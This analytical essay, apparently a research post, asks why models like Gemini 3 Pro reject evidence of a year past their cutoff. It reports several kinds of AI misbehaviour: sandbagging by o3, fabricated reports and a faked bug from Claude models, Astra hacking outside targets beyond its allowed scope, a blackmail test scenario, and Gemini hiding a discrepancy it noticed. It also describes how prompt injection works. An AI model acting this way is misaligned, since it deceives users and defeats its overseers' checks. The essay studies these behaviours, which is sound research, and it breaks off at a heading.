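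A model may score well on recent fact-checked claims simply because it rejects whatever is unfamiliar, since fact-checkers tend to pick claims that turn out to be false. Accuracy counts both rejecting true claims and accepting false ones as errors, so it can stay high even as the model rejects more true claims. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether models reject more true claims when the claims are recent.

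A proper test would show the same model true reports from successive months and count how many it rejected. It would also check what the model already knew, because a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns. *FutureBench* (2026) includes such a check by having models answer each question without supporting text before testing how they use a passage. It has 1,827 items about events before the models' cutoffs and 1,802 about events after them.

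If this view is right, models with more recent knowledge cutoffs should cause fewer arguments. The autumn 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* appears to give a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for all four models listed, which would have left them only a few months out of date. That could be one reason so few cases date from late 2026, though most of the earlier cases involved Google's models rather than Anthropic's.

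### Does disbelief vanish once search works?

The second prediction is easier to check but has less support. Karpathy's exchange fits it well, but the searches in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* do not, because Gemini 3 Pro received current pages and still treated them as satire or simulation in its reasoning text. The essay describes the model much as Karpathy did, as starting out convinced that it is 2024 and needing search to correct it. In the essay's examples, search corrected the model's answer, but much of that conviction remained.

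Defenders can reply that a model with working search access may still retrieve pages that are old, undated or contradictory. If an undated page listing the "latest" AI models is a year old, a newer page will seem to conflict with it. A model that finds three old pages and one new one has some reason to hesitate over the new one. Pęzik and colleagues add that a model with search may fail to notice that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results.

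This view explains many wrong answers, and it may explain the contradictory years in Google's AI Overviews. It explains little about the Gemini 3 Pro case, where the search returned the current information that was supposedly missing, but the model treated the pages as suspect because they were dated 2026. Some results that the essay doesn't quote may have been confusing, but nothing in the quoted reasoning suggests this.

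A more modest version of the view is still plausible. A handful of search results may be too little to outweigh years of training text, so search reduces disbelief without ending it. This fits the mostly reasonable answers. But it means the evidence was available, and it doesn't explain why the model gave that evidence so little weight.

### From not knowing to calling evidence forged

A model with no knowledge of an event can say that it doesn't know, accept the report provisionally, ask for a source, or call the report false. Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain which of these it does. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" when it lacked an answer. On events after the last drop in each model's knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the time, compared with 32% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 13% for Google's small Gemma 3 4B. The models with low rates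 mostly answered anyway, although their knowledge of events had also dropped.

The best evidence that ignorance can lead directly to an accusation of forgery comes from *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026). To confirm that their models knew nothing of the period, Zhang and Stadie asked about 20 dated events from 2026, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them. They then showed four models single passages of news, stated the date, and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The models called 46% of the genuine passages fabricated. Zhang and Stadie conclude that real and invented news look the same to a model that cannot check either. Gemini 3's dismissal of Karpathy's headlines as fake therefore seems fairly ordinary, since these models made the same mistake without anyone arguing with them or trying to trick them about the year.

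The detailed results fit this view less well. Claude Sonnet 5 called 68% of the genuine passages fabricated, Gemini 3.7 Flash 53%, GPT-5.6 42% and GLM-5.3 Flash only 20%. All four had shown the same ignorance of 2026, so ignorance cannot explain the differences. The models also flagged 98% of the invented passages, so something in the text helped them tell genuine passages from invented ones.

The task mattered even more. When Zhang and Stadie asked models to use the invented articles in a forecast, the models questioned the invented event in their written reasons only 4 to 6% of the time. They were no more able to check the articles when asked whether they were authentic, but that question made them suspicious. Karpathy's exchange resembles the authenticity task, since he and the model were arguing about whether his evidence was real. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, however, the user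 asked ordinary questions about the news, and the model still became suspicious.

Gemini 3 also had knowledge that could have prevented the accusation. Text from before 2025 mentions that people use language models long after their training data end, so a model could infer that it was probably running at some later date and should expect unfamiliar news. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested training models to expect search results as surprising as the news would be to someone who had spent many months in a cave. Such a model would know no more about 2025 than Gemini 3 did, but it would have less reason to take an unfamiliar headline for a fake.

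## The view that disbelief is reasonable caution

One view is that a model should doubt a headline when it cannot tell whether the headline is real, because people lie to assistants, and an assistant that accepted every surprising claim would be easy to exploit. On this view, Gemini 3 followed a sensible policy when it argued with Karpathy, although the policy gave the wrong result in this case.

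### Why an assistant has reason to be suspicious

Karpathy could check the year on his phone, in a newspaper or with a neighbour, but Gemini 3 had only the text and images in the conversation, which anyone can forge. Nothing in a pasted Wikipedia entry proves that it came from Wikipedia, and a language model can write a convincing imitation in seconds.

Users do try to fool assistants, for amusement or to get round their rules. Researchers do it on a larger scale. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) has a bank of roughly ten thousand invented facts. Gemini 3 seems to have thought Karpathy was tricking it. In a post that The Hans India quotes, he wrote that it kept inventing reasons why he must be doing so or "playing some elaborate joke on it".

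Another danger of web pages is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page or document to mislead or redirect a model that reads it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, the use of fake emails to trick people. Fortune (2025) gives the example of text, invisible to human readers, that directs an assistant to share the user's emails. The attack can work because the developer's instructions and the page's contents reach the model together, with no reliable boundary between them. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

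Early prompt injections were blunt commands, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones now resemble ordinary messages. In 2025, outside researchers reported one that was written as a work email about a restructuring project and succeeded in half of the tests. OpenAI writes that software that screens incoming text finds such an attack as hard to recognise as a lie or misinformation. This supports the cautious view, because a model that judges such messages itself has to doubt plausible statements as well as strange commands.

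The harm from believing too easily is also well documented. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes publishing an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He had made up the contest. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact. Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* adds that the trick did not work on Claude, and that other chatbots took the page more seriously after he added a line saying it was not satire.

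Small models do even worse. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three of them on passages containing a planted wrong answer. When the models did answer, they repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time and gave some other wrong answer 36.2% of the time. They overrode the passage with correct knowledge from training only 4.3% of the time.

### Does training against injection cause the disbelief?

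The argument so far would justify a model's suspicion but doesn't explain its cause. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, who admitted to a limited understanding of the subject, wondered how much of Gemini's behavior was a side effect of making it resistant to prompt injection, because the commenter thought attacks on language models often involve getting the model to believe strange things about its situation.

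In May 2025, six months before Gemini 3 Pro came out, Google DeepMind (2025) described its continuing work to make Gemini more resilient to prompt injection. That work could have influenced Gemini 3 Pro, but the timing does not establish what went into the model's training, or that any of it affected how the model treats dates.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports experiments on other models showing that training against prompt injection can make a model reject harmless material. The trained models rejected harmless content because it came late in the prompt, and they rejected more of it on topics that the training examples did not cover. Search results arrive after the user's question, and news from after the cutoff is unfamiliar, so both tendencies could plausibly produce the kind of doubt that Kaufman saw. The finding is about prompts in general, though,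 not news or dates in particular.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that the training did more damage to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The share of their first actions that were valid fell from 97–98% to between 23 and 54%. These failures came before the agents had read any tool output, so distrust of what they read cannot explain them, and a general loss of competence is more likely. The trained models also refused harmless content more often, yet let 62 to 73% of attacks through.

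*RAISED* (2026) reports that ordinary training against prompt injection shifted a model's output on 500 harmless questions and could leave tasks unfinished when they depended on guidance in a tool's output. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, largely avoided the shift, so developers may be able to prevent some of these side effects.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests more closely whether caution reduces belief in true reports. The researchers asked models, answering as simulated American adults, to rate the believability of claims about events after October 2023 on a scale from 1 to 7. Some models first read a briefing on persuasion techniques common in misinformation. The briefing lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower its rating of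 false ones, so the model became worse at telling them apart. When the researchers added a short reminder that a persuasion technique does not make a claim false, the model's ratings of true claims rose and its ratings of false claims fell. GPT-4o-mini distinguished true from false claims better after the briefing, with or without the reminder.

Suspicion does not always have this drawback. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) added one sentence to the prompts of models debating a question, warning that the extra information they had received might be unreliable. When every model in the debate had a false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The warning made no measurable difference when the passage was true or when there was no passage.

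Both experiments changed a prompt, but the commenter asked about training. A direct test would give the same search results from after the cutoff to one model before and after it was trained to resist prompt injection, and count how often each version called them fake. Without such a test, the suggestion remains a reasonable guess.

### An example with Bayes' rule

How much doubt is reasonable depends on how likely a claim was beforehand and how strongly the evidence favours it. Bayes' rule combines the two. Let L be the claim that the stated later year is right, and E the evidence the model sees:

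P(L given E) = P(E given L) × P(L) ÷ [P(E given L) × P(L) + P(E given not L) × P(not L)]

P(L), the probability before the evidence, is the prior. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a model assigns L a prior of 2%, then runs a search that returns pages from the later year. It assigns such pages a probability of 0.9 if L is true and 0.05 if L is false, perhaps because of a joke site or a faulty tool. The pages are therefore 18 times as likely if L is true as if it is false. The rule gives L a new probability of 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%.

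Screenshots from a user are weaker evidence, because someone playing a joke could also supply them. If the model assigns them a probability of 0.9 when L is true and 0.5 when L is false, they favor L by a factor of only 1.8.

| Prior for the later year | After search results (18 times likelier) | After a user's screenshots (1.8 times likelier) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 64% |
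| 95% | 99.7% | 97% |

A model with a prior of 2% can reason correctly from current search results and still conclude that the year is probably the old one. Karpathy's articles would hardly have changed its estimate, so if one accepts that prior, Gemini 3's continued disbelief was the correct response.

The same numbers fit the end of Gemini 3's argument with Karpathy less well. Gemini 3 conceded after one round of searching, but the model in the example would still have thought Karpathy was probably wrong. To go from a prior of 2% to above 50%, it would need evidence more than 49 times as likely if the later year were right as if it were wrong. Gemini 3 may have started with a higher prior, treated its own search results as much stronger evidence than in the example, or not followed Bayes' rule.

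Experimental evidence supports the last possibility. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models arithmetic problems together with an answer from an outside source, and measured how much weight the models kept on their initial preferences. Under Bayes' rule this weight is 1. In all nine models it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave up their own view too readily. At a weight of 0.4, the model in the example would go from 2% to about 79% after the search results.

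The weight was larger when the outside answer came from a user's sentence than when it came from a tool. Gemini 3 showed a similar difference when it rejected headlines from Karpathy but accepted the same headlines from its search tool. Arithmetic is very different from news, but the results suggest that language models don't usually err by holding too strongly to a prior. Either the date is an exception, or the prior for the old year is very strong.

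### How likely is the later year to begin with?

The conclusion in the example depends mostly on the prior of 2%, which is hard to defend. People can use a finished model only after its training data end, so the current date is always later than the cutoff, usually by months and sometimes by years.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives the model's release date as 18 November 2025, about ten months after its cutoff. Of the first year after release, 44 days (12%) fell in 2025 and the rest in 2026. Google Cloud withdrew this preview version on 26 March 2026, so those 44 days were 34% of the roughly 129 days it was available there. None of its days in service fell in 2024, the year it argued to Karpathy that it was.

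Long gaps between a model's training cutoff and its use are normal. *BlindToChange* (2026) tested models with search in a study from October 2026, and the latest cutoff that any of their providers reported was January 2026. Errors in stated cutoffs are also no reason to believe that the old year is still current. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a model that denied knowing of any events from November 2023 onward, but gave information about a 15 November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when the system prompt told it that its cutoff was in that month. If a model knows about events after its stated cutoff, it must be running even later than those events.

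A model has to estimate its own cutoff and often guesses too early. This is the best defense of a 2% prior, but the error is too small to justify one. Suppose a model estimates its cutoff as July 2024, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A five-month gap before release, like Claude Fable 5's, would put its release in December 2024, and about eleven months of a year's use would fall in 2025. A ten-month gap, like Gemini 3 Pro's, would put all of its use after 2024. Even with a wrong cutoff and no knowledge of 2025, the model should therefore put the chance that 2024 is over above 90%.

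The argument supports accepting a later year, but not every year a user might name. If a user tells a model with a 2025 cutoff that it is 2040, the claim is much less likely to be true, and the model should require better evidence. The argument also allows doubt about individual events, since a particular story about 2026 can be false even if the year is 2026. The model may have little knowledge with which to judge such stories, which is why *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* treats facts from after the cutoff as having no prior to overcome.

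### How common are planted pages?

The example also assumed that if the later year were wrong, a search would still have a 5% chance of returning pages from that year. Studies of prompt injection give some idea of whether 5% is too high.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for known injection phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. Their search would have missed injections in unfamiliar wording, and they did not count ordinary false claims such as Germain's. Most of the common templates are unrelated to the current year. The most frequent one is an instruction to return random numbers, and others are requests for a story or an editorial. One template, found on 540 pages of a single site, comes closer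 to manipulating belief. It is an instruction to treat the page as the authority on its subject and trust no other source.

The models rarely followed these instructions. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance was highest among smaller models reading plain text, at up to 8%, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models had access to the page's structure.

Google also searched Common Crawl for injections and found mostly pranks, attempts at promotion and crude experiments, though malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the text that looked like an injection was harmless, and much of it came from articles explaining injections. An assistant that treats every suspicious-looking page as an attack will also mistake harmless pages for attacks, because attacks are rare and many honest pages look odd.

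A false date would also be much harder to plant than Germain's false claim about a hot-dog champion. He probably succeeded because almost nobody else had written about the subject. The year appears on news reports, government notices, shop pages and sports results, and anyone trying to make a search return the wrong year would have to alter a great many of them.

### Ten screenshots from one user

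Several pieces of evidence are stronger than one only if each could be false independently of the others. If Karpathy had been forging headlines, he could have forged ten as easily as one, so nine more from him should have added little to the first.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for this. If k reports have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent reports. A correlation of 0 means that the errors have nothing to do with each other, and 1 means that the reports are all wrong together or all right together. The formula is exact for errors that follow a normal distribution, so it gives only rough figures for screenshots. Here it is applied to ten of them, each 1.8 times likelier if the later year is right, shown to a model with a prior of 2%:

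| Correlation between errors | Worth how many independent screenshots | Probability of the later year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5% |

The lower rows are the realistic ones for screenshots from a stranger. If Gemini 3 started from a low prior, it could therefore see many articles from Karpathy and remain almost as doubtful as before.

Live results from separate outlets are strong evidence of the current year, because two outlets are very unlikely to both get the year wrong, even though they may copy the same mistaken story. The pages that made Gemini 3 Pro suspicious in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* included one from Ocean State Media, a regional broadcaster, and one from the US Space Force. If independent sets of results were each 18 times more likely under the later year, two sets would raise the probability of that year from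 2% to 87%, and three would raise it to 99%.

A sceptic can object that all these pages arrive through one search tool. If the tool is faulty or staged, every page is false, and more searches through it don't help. If the 5% in the example is the chance of a staged tool, then however many pages the model reads, the evidence can't be more than 20 times as likely under the later year as under the earlier one. A prior of 2% therefore can't rise above 29%. This explains how a model could read many consistent pages and stay unconvinced. But the explanation again depends on the low prior, because the first set of results is enough to convince a model that starts at 95%.

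Some current models can adjust for related evidence when they know how it arose. Shao and colleagues showed models six reports from two sources and told them how closely the errors were correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source should count as 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly this weight, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64. When told to count each source only once, Opus and Sol did so, and their answers got worse where the reports were independent, so a blanket rule of caution can harm a model that already weighs the evidence correctly.

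Outside such conditions, models tend to give too much weight to repeated claims. In work summarised by *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), repeating one source word for word swayed models as strongly as real agreement between sources. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much weight to several medical papers from the same trial, even when they could recognise the common origin. Repetition may also have helped Germain's hoax. When a rival reporter published her own invented ranking, a chatbot still named him as champion. He suspects this was because a few blog posts and his BBC article had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article called it false.

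### Which dismissals caution can defend

Caution can justify doubting a screenshot that nothing else supports. With search off, Gemini 3 could not confirm Warren Buffett's investment in Alphabet, and it would have been right to say so. Caution can also justify the initial suspicions of the Workloft agent, and those of ChatGPT and Perplexity about Maduro's capture, but not their confident denials when a quick check would have given the answer.

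Doubt about a screenshot does not justify calling it a forgery. Gemini 3 listed "dead giveaways" of forgery in Wikipedia entries that were genuine, so it was inventing evidence for a conclusion it had already reached. A cautious response would have been to say that it could not tell whether the entries were real.

Caution also does not justify certainty that the year is still the cutoff year. Even if every headline Karpathy showed the model had been fake, this would not have been evidence that the year was 2024, because people can fake headlines in any year. The most likely date would still have been some months or years after the model's cutoff. Gemini 2.5's list of explanations in April 2025 similarly omitted the most likely one, that its own information was old.

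Prompt injection does not change this, because a model can refuse a page's instructions and still accept its date. OpenAI's defences work partly on this principle, limiting what an attacker can achieve even if the model is deceived. For example, the assistant asks the user to confirm before it sends private information to a third party. An assistant about to send someone's emails to a stranger has good reason to require strong evidence. But Kaufman had asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the Department of War, and there was little risk in accepting the year from a military website.

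## The view that the model suspects a test or a fictional scenario

In one of Kaufman's exchanges, the prompt stated the current date, and Gemini 3 Pro took this as further evidence that it was being tested. Missing knowledge does not predict this reaction, and neither does caution about liars, because the date in a prompt usually comes from the operator.

A model may reject evidence of the current year because it has learned to expect fictional scenarios. Developers train and test assistants on very large numbers of constructed tasks with made-up companies, emails and events, so a model may come to treat a date beyond its knowledge as another made-up detail.

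### Three suspicions

A model that doubts its evidence may suspect that the user is lying, that the scenario is fictional, or that it is being tested. If it suspects a lie, it has reason to argue, as Gemini 3 did with Karpathy. If it suspects fiction, it can accept the premise and answer within it, and the user may never notice its doubt. If it suspects a test, it will try to work out whether the evaluator wants it to dispute the premise or accept it. Kaufman's model suspected both fiction and a test.

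Anthropic has found internal signs of all three suspicions in its Claude models. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a method called the J-lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to write that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active while the model reads a passage, even if the model never writes them.

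| What Claude was doing | Words the J-lens found | Likely suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Reading search results that an auditor had fabricated | "fake", "injection", "fraud", "poison" | Someone is deceiving the model |
| Playing a character other than Claude | "fictional", "disclaimer" | The scenario is fiction |
| Reading a staged scenario that tempts it to blackmail someone | "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark" | The scenario is a test |

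The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that the fabricated search results came from an auditing agent, which had invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about. The model chose recent research on how language models work internally, and the auditor returned false reports that Anthropic had closed its team in that field and released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 left these reports out of its answer and made up research progress instead. It was right that the results were fake, but it did not tell the user in its answer that it had rejected them.

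A single word such as "fake" is not enough to show that a model suspects a test or a fictional scenario. The word also appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to fake a discovery by inserting a bug and reporting it.

### How a model could learn to expect invented worlds

Google trained Gemini 3 Pro before 2026, so any training prompt dated February 2026 described invented events. A model that learned to treat such dates as fictional would have been right throughout training, but almost always wrong once February 2026 arrived, because most prompts with that date then came from people using the product.

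This explains how the habit could arise, but it does not show that Google's training contained such prompts. There is better evidence that training can strengthen a general suspicion of artificial settings. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during training and found that patterns for "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger.

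OpenAI's o3 changed in a similar way during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied a part of this stage that aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. On tests of whether the model would deceive or cheat, the share of runs in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. On tests of ability the share stayed at zero, so the model had not simply started mentioning tests everywhere.

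The same post, on OpenAI's alignment research blog, also tracks a broader behavior that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. A plausible cause is that guessing what a grader wants helps a model earn reward on many different tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

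Google saw related behavior in Gemini 3 Pro before Kaufman did. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the month the model was released, has an appendix on evaluation awareness. Staff who read the model's reasoning found a number of transcripts in which it clearly recognized that it was a language model in an artificial environment. When training tasks seemed contradictory or impossible, it expressed frustration, sometimes along with the thought that the environment might be unrealistic. During one such task, it wrote, "My trust in reality is fading", and added an emoticon of a person flipping a table.

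Google does not say how common its examples were, and they come from constructed tasks, where the model's suspicion was correct. The examples show that the model already sometimes explained strange material this way when it was released to the public.

### Tasks that assign a false date

Some tasks deliberately give a model the wrong date. For example, a bank checking a trading strategy against past markets needs a model to reason as if it were 2015 and ignore everything that happened later. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this.

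Ding and colleagues asked about past events as if it were 1, 14 or 30 days before each event, and counted an answer as a leak if it gave the real outcome. They stated the date as either an assumption ("Assume today is May 1, 2009") or a rule ("Use only information available before May 1, 2009"), and placed it before or after the question. The rule produced fewer leaks than the assumption, although both set the same limit, and either wording worked better before the question than after it. They conclude that a date in the prompt influences a model's style of answer but doesn't make it check whether each fact was available at the time.

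They then trained two small open models to do that checking. GPT-5.4 judged whether sample answers respected the assigned date and explained why, and the small models learned to produce the same critiques. Each original question became 12 training examples, half of which told the model to assume that today was a past date.

| Model | Leaks, 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
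| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Under this scoring, an honest forecast that turns out to be right also counts as a leak. That probably inflates the figures for one day before the event, when the outcome is often easy to predict. It matters less for the training result, since the trained model almost never gave the real outcome at any distance from the event.

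Training of this kind teaches a model that "today is" can introduce an instruction about what information to use, regardless of the actual date. A model might then treat a real date in a system prompt the same way. But the dates in these tasks are in the past, within the model's knowledge, whereas Gemini 3 Pro doubted a date later than anything it knew. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, also don't suggest that Google had trained its models heavily on such tasks. It was the worst of the three commercial models at keeping to an assigned date, and it barely improved when that date was further from the event.

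Google tested Gemini 3 Pro under an assigned date. In a challenge that required the model to act without raising suspicion, the environment gave the time as 6 a.m. on 22 November 2024. The model sent an email, searched for it, and found a timestamp of 8 a.m. It reasoned that this might be a "simulation artifact" or its own misreading, and continued without mentioning the discrepancy. The guess was sensible because the model was in a simulation, but the same reasoning would lead it to wrong conclusions about a real inbox or a real page dated 2026.

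### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. If so, it is unusual for a model to mistake an ordinary question about the news for a test.

Figures from real use support this, although they measure slightly different things:

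- Live in the Future reports that Anthropic, using a method that translates internal activity into text, found unspoken suspicion of a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations.
- Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, and in about 0.01% of recent conversations with OpenAI's coding agent inside the company.
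- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts evaluation awareness at 0.76% in a set of real coding tasks from inside the company.

OpenAI also replayed those coding tasks with newer models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had the new model write that turn, and used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. Across 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. Several models had produced the original conversations, so the rise from 0.76% does not isolate the effect of the simulation. But the simulated tools are a plausible cause, since a judge comparing Astra's replayed turns with the originals picked the replay as the real one only 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a perfect simulation.

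Kaufman's Gemini suspected a test in at least two of the four exchanges he quotes. If each question independently had a 1% chance of raising that suspicion, two or more in a set of four would raise it about once in 1,700 sets. Gemini 3 Pro may be more suspicious than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Kaufman chose questions about recent news to show the problem. Even so, a rate this far above 1% makes it unlikely that the model suspected a test at random. Something in those questions or their search results probably set it off, and the unfamiliar date is the obvious candidate.

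### Cause or explanation after the fact

The main objection to this view is that a model that writes "I am being tested" may be explaining a conflict it has already found between the date and its knowledge. In that case the conflict, rather than the suspicion of a test, would cause the disbelief.

Several details support this reading. Gemini 3 Pro doubted 2026 throughout Kaufman's questions, but its explanation changed from one question to the next. When a user gave Gemini 2.5 a date in 2025, it rated a typo as more likely than a test. In Google's email example, the model noticed the wrong timestamp before it thought of a simulation.

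The wording of the reasoning is also an imprecise guide to what the model has inferred. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organisation, for many things connected with deception or testing, and more often than it used "OpenAI". In the Astra system card, OpenAI cautions that its judgments from a model's reasoning about whether awareness of oversight led to an action are "necessarily not causal".

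The best opposing evidence comes from Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which intervened inside the model instead of relying on what it wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The J-lens detected internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

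With the patterns intact, the model said in 71% of runs, in its reasoning, that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. With the patterns removed, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Removing the suspicion changed the model's behavior, so the suspicion was more than an explanation given afterwards. It was only one of several influences, since in most of the altered runs the model still refused, on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

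The list of words removed in the experiment includes words about both fiction and testing, so the experiment cannot show which of the two suspicions mattered. Its scenario was also contrived in many ways, while Kaufman's questions were ordinary apart from the year, so the result may not apply to them.

The two readings can both be partly right. An unfamiliar date might make the model suspect a test or a fictional scenario, and that suspicion might then keep it from accepting the date, since more search results add little evidence if the search tool itself may be staged.

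Two experiments could help distinguish these possibilities. One would give a model the same question and search results with every date removed. The other would keep the dates but remove the model's internal patterns for testing and fiction, as Anthropic did, then ask the model what year it is.

| Change | If a general suspicion of tests causes the disbelief | If the date conflict causes both |
|---|---|---|
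| Remove the dates, keep the news | The model still suspects a test | Mentions of a test become rarer |
| Keep the dates, remove the patterns for testing and fiction | The model accepts 2026 more often | The model still doubts 2026 and gives another reason |

If removing the dates made the suspicion disappear, and removing the patterns made the model accept 2026, then the dates would be causing the suspicion and the suspicion would be sustaining the model's doubt about the year. News about an unfamiliar vice president reveals a later year even without a date, so a further version of the first experiment should use undated news that the model already knows. Anyone with access to the model could run the first experiment, but the second requires its weights, which Google does not release.

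Schoen and Nitishinskaya told a model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its release. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common over training only in the first version, where the model could gain by doing badly. Since the model was told in both versions that it was in an evaluation, the increase must have depended on the incentive as well as on recognising a test.

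### What would follow if models always suspected a test

Some commenters have joked that Gemini's confusion solves the problem of making AI behave, because as long as the world stays strange enough, the model will assume it is being tested and behave well. The blackmail experiment gives this idea some support, since Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed nobody while it still suspected a test.

But suspecting a test does not always lead a model to behave well. In one test of o3, the model encountered information that a high score would have consequences such as the loss of some abilities, which gave it an incentive to underperform. Between the end of the training stage that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied and the model's release, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and the rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

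A model may also take risks because it thinks its environment is simulated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, raises this possibility in its contribution to the Astra system card. It notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. In the institute's own simulated hacking challenges, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not yet say how much this affected its actions.

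Constant suspicion would also make good test results harder to trust. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company is building tests from real internal transcripts, and it monitors models in use so that its case for their safety does not rest on tests alone. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, writes in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

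Evaluation awareness seems to be growing. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, infers that later Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes its approach. That goes beyond the evidence, since a rising rate can level off, and the low rates in real use suggest that models still treat most ordinary conversations as real.

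In everyday work, the harm would often be that the model fails to report a problem. Gemini 3 Pro thought the simulation might have produced the email with the wrong timestamp, and did not mention it. In a real office, the same discrepancy could come from a misconfigured mail server or a forged message, and the user would want to know.

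## The view that the model has no single belief about the date

The model may have no single belief about what year it is, although the explanations so far assume that it takes the year to be about 2024 and disagree about why. Its statements, its grammar and its reasoning text can imply different years. When Kaufman asked who leads the Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro answered that the department "is currently led by" Pete Hegseth, as someone living in 2026 would. Yet in the reasoning text that *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes for the same question, the model treats news from 2026 as satire.

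Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares a model to a book that names pizza as the best food on page five and pasta on page 17. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* quotes him: "What does the book really think? And you're like: 'It's a book!'" The comparison comes from experiments on Claude, in which Anthropic found that the model uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If a model gives two contradictory answers, it may have used different mechanisms to produce them.

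Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University did the closest study of this idea for dates. They measured which year a model treats as current in two ways, then tried to change both results.

### Measuring the year by grammar and by asking

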